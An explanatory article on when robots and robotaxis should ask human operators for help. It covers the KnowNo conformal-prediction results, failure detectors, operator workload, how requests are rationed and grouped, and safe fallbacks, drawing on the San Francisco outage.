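Laboratory experiments can measure both how often a robot asks for help and how much the help improves its work. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this with a system called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Suppose somebody tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a confidence score. The robot discards the options that score below a cut-off. It acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks the person.

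The team uses conformal prediction to set the cut-off, with 400 examples whose right answers are known. To meet a target of 85%, they choose a cut-off that keeps the right answer among the remaining options at least that often. They make it slightly stricter than the basic formula requires, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. This addresses the problem, described earlier, of a small calibration set that happens to be too easy.

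The KnowNo paper compares its method with a robot that never asks for help, and with a simpler method that adds options until their raw confidences reach a set total. Both tasks below used real robots.

| Task | Method | How often it asked | Correct plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 58% of steps, 92% of runs | 76% | 74% |
| | Simpler method | 72% of steps, every run | 76% | 72% |
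| | Never asks | 0% | 41% | 38% |
| Kitchen errands, target 85% | KnowNo | 67% of runs | 87% | 76% |
| | Simpler method | 81% of runs | 87% | 75% |
| | Never asks | 0% | 62% | 51% |

The help rates are high partly because the team deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, which is why the kitchen robot chose correctly in 87% of runs but finished the task in 76%. It also depends on the person always answering correctly and, like other conformal guarantees, on new tasks resembling the calibration examples.

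KnowNo fixes a target success rate and asks for help as often as needed to meet it. When GPT-3.5, which was worse at choosing among the options, replaced the original language model, the planner still met the 85% target but asked for help in 86% of cases. A company with a fixed number of operators must instead limit the requests and accept whatever success rate results. If 1,000 kitchen robots each ran ten errands an hour and asked for help in 67% of them, and each request took an operator 30 seconds, the company would need about 56 operators.

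Römer and colleagues published robot failure detectors in 2025 and 2026. Nobody responded to the detectors' alarms, but we can estimate from their error rates how often a robot would ask for help. Suppose one run in ten would fail without help, and an operator rescues every failing run that the detector flags.

| Detector | Runs in which the robot asks | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% |
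| FIPER (2025), constant threshold | 18% | 96% |
| FIPER (2025), quantile for each step | 41% | 99% |
| Policy disagreement (2026) | 23% | 96% |

Moving FIPER from the constant threshold to the stricter one more than doubles the operators' work and rescues another 3% of runs.

### Rationing, grouping and waiting safely

When there are more requests than operators can handle, they can start with those expected to prevent the most harm per second of their time. Suppose one request takes ten seconds to answer and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing £10,000 of harm, which makes it worth £1 a second. Another has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the same harm but takes five minutes, so it is worth about 33p a second and should wait.

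Rationing raises the chance of missing a danger if cars at the back of the queue eventually drive on without an answer. The ranking depends on estimated probabilities, which are least reliable for novel dangers, so an unfamiliar danger could get a low score and stay at the back. Operators could spend some time answering a random sample of low-ranked requests to estimate how many dangers the ranking misses.

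Zoox, another robotaxi company, limits demand for help instead. It told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. The remaining cars can then keep the same threshold, so they don't miss more dangers. This works better before a surge in requests than during one, because cars already on the road still need help getting off it.

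Grouping requests lets staff answer many cars at once. According to Waymo's filing, staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, which is a change detector applied to the alarms themselves, and can then mark a whole region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

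This frees operators for other requests, which should reduce the number of dangers missed elsewhere. But a shared answer can be wrong for a particular intersection. During the December outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that had stopped asking about dark lights would still need to notice the officer. A wrong shared answer also affects many crossings. If operators judge 100 dangerous crossings separately and wrongly approve 5% of them, they make about five mistakes. If one decision covers all 100, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 are wrongly approved. Remote staff do make such errors. Senator Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

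A safe fallback makes slow answers less harmful. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that an Aurora driverless truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers it. The fallback doesn't change how many dangers the truck's detector misses, but it keeps a late answer from leaving the truck in a traffic lane. If the fallback is instead to drive on after a time limit, every danger still awaiting an answer at that point becomes a miss.

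A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe for hundreds. One car waiting at a traffic light that has lost power is a nuisance, but in San Francisco the waiting cars held up buses and fire engines. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult with a system that treats each car as independent.

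Companies can test for this before the next emergency. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises with the city to test them. In one useful exercise, a company could have several hundred parked cars request help at the same moment and measure how long the last one waits. It would need to repeat the exercise as it expands. Waymo served six cities in February 2026. By August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), it was deploying cars to 15, and the cars were still encountering situations they had not been prepared for.
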